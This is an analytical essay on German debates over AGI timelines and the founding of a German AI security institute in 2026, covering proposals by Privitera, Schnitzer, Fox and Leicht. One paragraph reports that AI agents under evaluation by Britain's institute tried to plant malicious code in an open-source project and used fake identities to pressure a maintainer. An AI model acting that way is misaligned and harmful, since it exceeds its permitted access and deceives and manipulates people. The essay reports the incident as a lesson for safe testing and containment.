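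Some of this looks weaker now. In April 2026 an Anthropic model found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities in widely used operating systems and browsers, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that AI fails at anything new. Bitkom cites calculations by the research organisation Epoch AI that growth in data and compute can continue until at least 2030. The warning that scaling laws might break down is still reasonable, since nobody can prove that a trend will hold. But the claim that scaling alone is not enough is a weaker argument against short timelines than it first appears, because developers constantly improve their algorithms and forecasters assume they will continue to. If AGI needs a new idea, its arrival depends on how soon someone has that idea, and AI that helps with research may make that happen sooner.

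Others object more to the attention AGI gets than to the dates. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a paper for the Berlin organisation AlgorithmWatch, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) say they take long-term risks seriously but think extreme scenarios make it harder to govern AI well. The philosopher Catrin Misselhorn, writing in the network's briefing, considers a superintelligence bent on destroying humanity unlikely. She is more concerned about the power AI gives to a few people and about how hard AI is to predict and control. The second concern is fairly close to Privitera and Schnitzer's own.

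Their answer to anyone who expects AGI later is that Germany would be unprepared in ten or twenty years too. This covers a good part of the disagreement, since 2045 is well after the Metaculus median and within the decade in which the surveyed researchers put the 50% mark. Bitkom similarly argues that its proposals would help with growth and innovation even if progress slowed abruptly. Kersting doubts that scaling leads to AGI, yet in the same month as the briefing he co-wrote *Cybernation Deutschland* (Binnig, Peters and colleagues, 2025), a strategy for a national AI infrastructure.

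Schnitzer's interview adds a further reason to start early. She said electricity took 30 years to show up clearly in the economic figures, because companies first had to reorganise around it. If AI is similar, AGI could exist long before it transforms German industry, and firms that begin late will wait longer for the benefits. She also thinks AI may move faster than electricity did, because developers now use it to build the next generation of AI.

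The answer works better for some of their proposals than for others. A stronger grid, faster permits and officials who understand AI will be useful whether AGI comes in 2029 or 2049. But chips age within a few years, so a GPU that Germany buys in 2026 will be of little use for an AGI that arrives in the 2040s. How many to buy now depends on how much AI Germans will use in the next few years, which depends heavily on when AGI arrives.

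## The call for state expertise, and talks on Europe's role

In October 2024, Privitera and Anton Leicht, his colleague at KIRA, argued in Table.Media that a government can prepare for AGI only if enough of its officials understand the technology. They wrote that other countries were quickly setting up AI security authorities, hiring top technical people and convening committees where officials could talk to experts from industry and science. They saw far too little of this determination in Germany. They thought the need was urgent, partly because Germany had to implement the EU's AI Act in a way that would last.

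That reason concerns regulation, since officials who enforce the Act must be able to judge what companies tell them about their models. National security became more prominent when Privitera and Schnitzer (2025) called for a German AI security institute on the British model. They also want the National Security Council to prepare for AGI, with the chancellor leading the effort. The council brings together ministers and heads of security agencies under the chancellor.

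Placing the work so high in government makes practical sense because AI affects defence, energy, schools and jobs, which belong to different ministries, and a digital minister cannot give orders to the others. But the work then depends on how much attention one busy politician gives it. A security council is also an odd place to handle industrial policy, which takes up much of the two articles.

### The design by Fox and Leicht

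KIRA's detailed plan for the institute is the March 2025 article that Fox and Leicht wrote without Privitera. They give the institute at most three tasks:

- spotting new trends in AI early and working out what they mean for policy
- advising the federal government on AI and national security
- doing technical research on AI-assisted threats to national security

They expect a narrow remit to keep it able to act, so they do not want it to study AI's effects on society in general or to write rules alongside the AI Act.

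Their main argument is that without its own institute, Germany depends on the United States and Britain to pass on what their institutes discover, and to do so in time. Those countries are least likely to share discoveries that affect their own interests. Even if they do share, the German government needs someone who can judge the information and decide what to do with it. Fox and Leicht also cite a report from the Hoover Institution, a conservative American think tank, that proposes a US-led coalition with Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, but not Germany.

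Fox and Leicht take Britain as their example. Its institute had more than 100 employees by early 2025 and tested leading models before release. They give the institute some of the credit for making Britain the third most important power in AI policy, after the United States and China. But Britain also hosted the first AI summit and is home to Google DeepMind, so a similar German institute might bring less influence than they suggest.

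For the legal form, they propose a company owned by the federal government, like SPRIND, the federal agency that funds high-risk inventions. In *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute*, Pralle, Frei and colleagues (2026) explain why this could help. A 2023 law lets SPRIND exceed the usual limit on pay at publicly funded bodies when it has compelling reasons. SPRIND can also carry over part of its federal funding to the next year, which is useful when research priorities change within months. But Parliament would have to grant a new company these freedoms, and Pralle and colleagues leave open whether an ordinary public body could have them too.

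Fox and Leicht suggest a budget of about €60 million a year, the amount they say Britain expected to spend. Pralle and colleagues put British funding at £66 million and report German proposals, the highest of which is "at least" €75 million. In a separate paper on the institute, Bitkom (2026) asks for at least €100 million over the first two years, or €50 million a year. The proposals are fairly close, and all are tiny compared with what Germany would need to spend on compute.

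### Does the EU's AI Office already do this job?

An obvious objection is that a German institute could duplicate the work of the EU's AI Office, which evaluates general-purpose models for all member states, and compete with it for the same few experts.

Fox and Leicht reply that the AI Office has no mandate for national security. They add that companies would find it easier to trust an institute that only gives advice than a regulator like the AI Office.

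The point about the mandate is sound. As Pralle and colleagues note, national security remains the responsibility of each member state, and the AI Act defines systemic risk by its impact on the EU market. A weakness specific to Germany's power grid could seriously concern the German government without meeting that definition.

The point about trust is less clear-cut. An adviser sees only what companies choose to show it, whereas the Commission can demand information. Wählisch (2026) writes in *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* that such an adviser may lose access to a developer's next model if it criticises the developer too harshly, while the developer can advertise that a government tested its model without revealing the results. Britain's institute can identify a dangerous ability, but it cannot necessarily make a company delay a release or strengthen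 its safeguards.

A German institute therefore makes sense as an addition to the AI Office but could not replace it. Germany would gain advice on its own vulnerabilities, but Brussels would still hold most of the power over developers.

### The institute Germany set up in 2026

Germany now has an early form of an AI security institute. On 8 June 2026, the National Security Council, chaired by Chancellor Friedrich Merz, decided to found it, and Die Zeit's *Bundesregierung gründet Sicherheitsinstitut für künstliche Intelligenz* (2026) reported the decision the next day. The government announced the institute's launch on 31 August. According to dpa-AFX's *Deutsches KI-Sicherheitsinstitut geht in Berlin an den Start* (2026), it began work without a photo call or much ceremony.

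For now the institute, known as DE-AISI, is a "virtual" one that draws on two existing agencies. The Federal Office for Information Security deals with cybersecurity. The Federal Network Agency is Germany's central authority for enforcing the AI Act.

| Feature | Fox and Leicht, March 2025 | Government plans, as Pralle and colleagues report them |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Risks to national security only | Security and safety of advanced models at first, then a wider remit that includes opportunities |
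| Powers | Advice and research | Advice and research |
| Relation to the Federal Network Agency | Clear division of labour | The agency forms part of the institute's core |
| Legal form | State-owned company | Undecided |
| Location | Not specified | Berlin for the first phase, open after that |

Privitera and Schnitzer got the institute they asked for, and the council they had named made the decision. This falls short of making the council responsible for AGI. Pralle and colleagues write that the decision seems to have been mainly about the cybersecurity problems that advanced models pose for Germany.

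There is little basis for crediting KIRA with the outcome. Germany had already endorsed the idea of such institutes in an international statement in Seoul in May 2024, and German AI researchers had called for one in an open letter. A public debate about Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities, may have influenced the outcome more than any article did. Wählisch reports that the subject gained wider attention during that debate, which was about whether attackers could use the model against Germany's financial system.

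Including the Federal Network Agency is the biggest departure from what Fox and Leicht wanted. If a developer lets the institute test an unreleased model and the test reveals a problem, the agency could use what it learned to ask the European Commission to act against the developer. A developer who expects this may not share the model. Pralle and colleagues suggest that the institute give the two agencies only general findings that do not identify a developer.

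Wählisch worries about the opposite failure, in which researchers find a serious danger but nobody has to act on it. He wants the government to settle in advance which authority can demand a correction, and when the institute must involve regulators or inform the public. The two concerns conflict because secrecy helps the institute get models to test but makes its findings harder to use. A sensible compromise would be to keep routine results confidential and publish a rule on which severe findings must go to a regulator. Some developers would still refuse to cooperate, but they would at least know the terms.

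Testing can itself be dangerous. In July 2026, AI agents that the British institute was evaluating took unauthorised actions on the live internet. One tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and created fake identities to pressure a maintainer to accept it. Wählisch writes that the institute had deliberately given the agent internet access and was not actively monitoring it, although its own staff discovered and disclosed the incident. Germany can learn from this before it begins similar tests, but the third task on Fox and Leicht's list requires strict containment as well as good researchers.

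People also disagree about how much the institute should cover. Bitkom largely shares Fox and Leicht's view and wants the institute to study offensive cyber abilities, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and mass manipulation, leaving employment, consumer protection, data protection and ethics to other bodies. Researchers at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence want to include privacy, ethics, human oversight and the use of AI in areas such as healthcare and policing. Those problems already affect many people, but other German authorities work on several of them and few officials anywhere can test a frontier model for dangerous abilities, which favours a narrow start. The institute should still be free to look beyond general-purpose AI, since Pralle and colleagues point out that a specialised model trained on genomes could help someone design a dangerous pathogen.

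Independence may be difficult for the institute, whatever its remit. Fox and Leicht want it to be scientifically and politically independent, but if it becomes a state-owned company, the government as sole shareholder will appoint its director and may give it instructions. The Trump administration renamed the American AI Safety Institute in 2025 and gave it a mission with more emphasis on competitiveness, which shows how quickly a new government can redirect such a body. Wählisch recommends stable funding, open research priorities and the freedom to publish unwelcome findings. Privitera and Schnitzer want the chancellor to back the institute, which would give it influence but also make these protections more important.

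### The keynote and the interviews

Privitera has also spoken about AI on his own, in the 2023 interview on the AI Act and on at least two later occasions, but little of what he said is on record.

Bitkom's programme lists the title of Privitera's September 2025 keynote in Berlin, "Towards a Better Environment for Frontier AI in Europe", but gives no abstract. The title could fit a speech about compute, lighter regulation, better safety testing or something else, so it is not evidence of his views on any of them.

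His most recent interview was a television conversation with the journalist Theo Koll, which the German public broadcaster phoenix (2026) announced for midnight on 10 October 2026. The press release opens with a quotation from Privitera, who says "I am worried" and that he believes "we are heading towards a situation that is hard to imagine". This is much more personal than anything in his two articles with Schnitzer, but he does not say in the quotation what the situation is. It could involve loss of control, misuse, mass unemployment or a Europe with no say over the technology. The texts he signed with others remain the better guide to his views on particular dangers.

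### Two publications by people close to him

In 2026 Fox co-wrote two publications about Europe's future with AI, and Privitera has a slight connection with one of them. *Europe 2031*, whose other authors include Daan Juijn and Alex Petropoulos, is a fictional scenario published in June. It follows two invented characters from January 2025 to March 2031, by which time Europe has almost lost the ability to decide its own future. The authors do not present it as a prediction.

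They thank Privitera and eleven other people for "help and feedback", and say that those thanked do not necessarily agree with the events or recommendations. He may have corrected a few details or commented on the whole draft. Leicht had a larger part, since they write that his strategic advice "heavily shaped" the story. All the contributors took part in a personal capacity, so the story is not a KIRA publication.

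The authors say they deliberately focus almost exclusively on European sovereignty. They see a serious chance that advanced AI goes badly wrong, through misuse, extreme concentration of power or a failure to align AI with human values, and they argue that Europe needs leverage before it can do much about these risks. Privitera's work also combines worry about AI with a wish for a stronger Europe, but the acknowledgement does not show that he accepts their argument for putting sovereignty first.

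The second publication, the "Transformative AI Strategy for Europe", followed in September 2026. It is an action plan for the EU and its member states to protect Europe's competitiveness, security and sovereignty. Bitkom's *After Europe 2031* (2026), which announces a workshop Fox led on 23 September, names Fox as a co-author and does not mention Privitera. There is no public evidence that Privitera signed the strategy.
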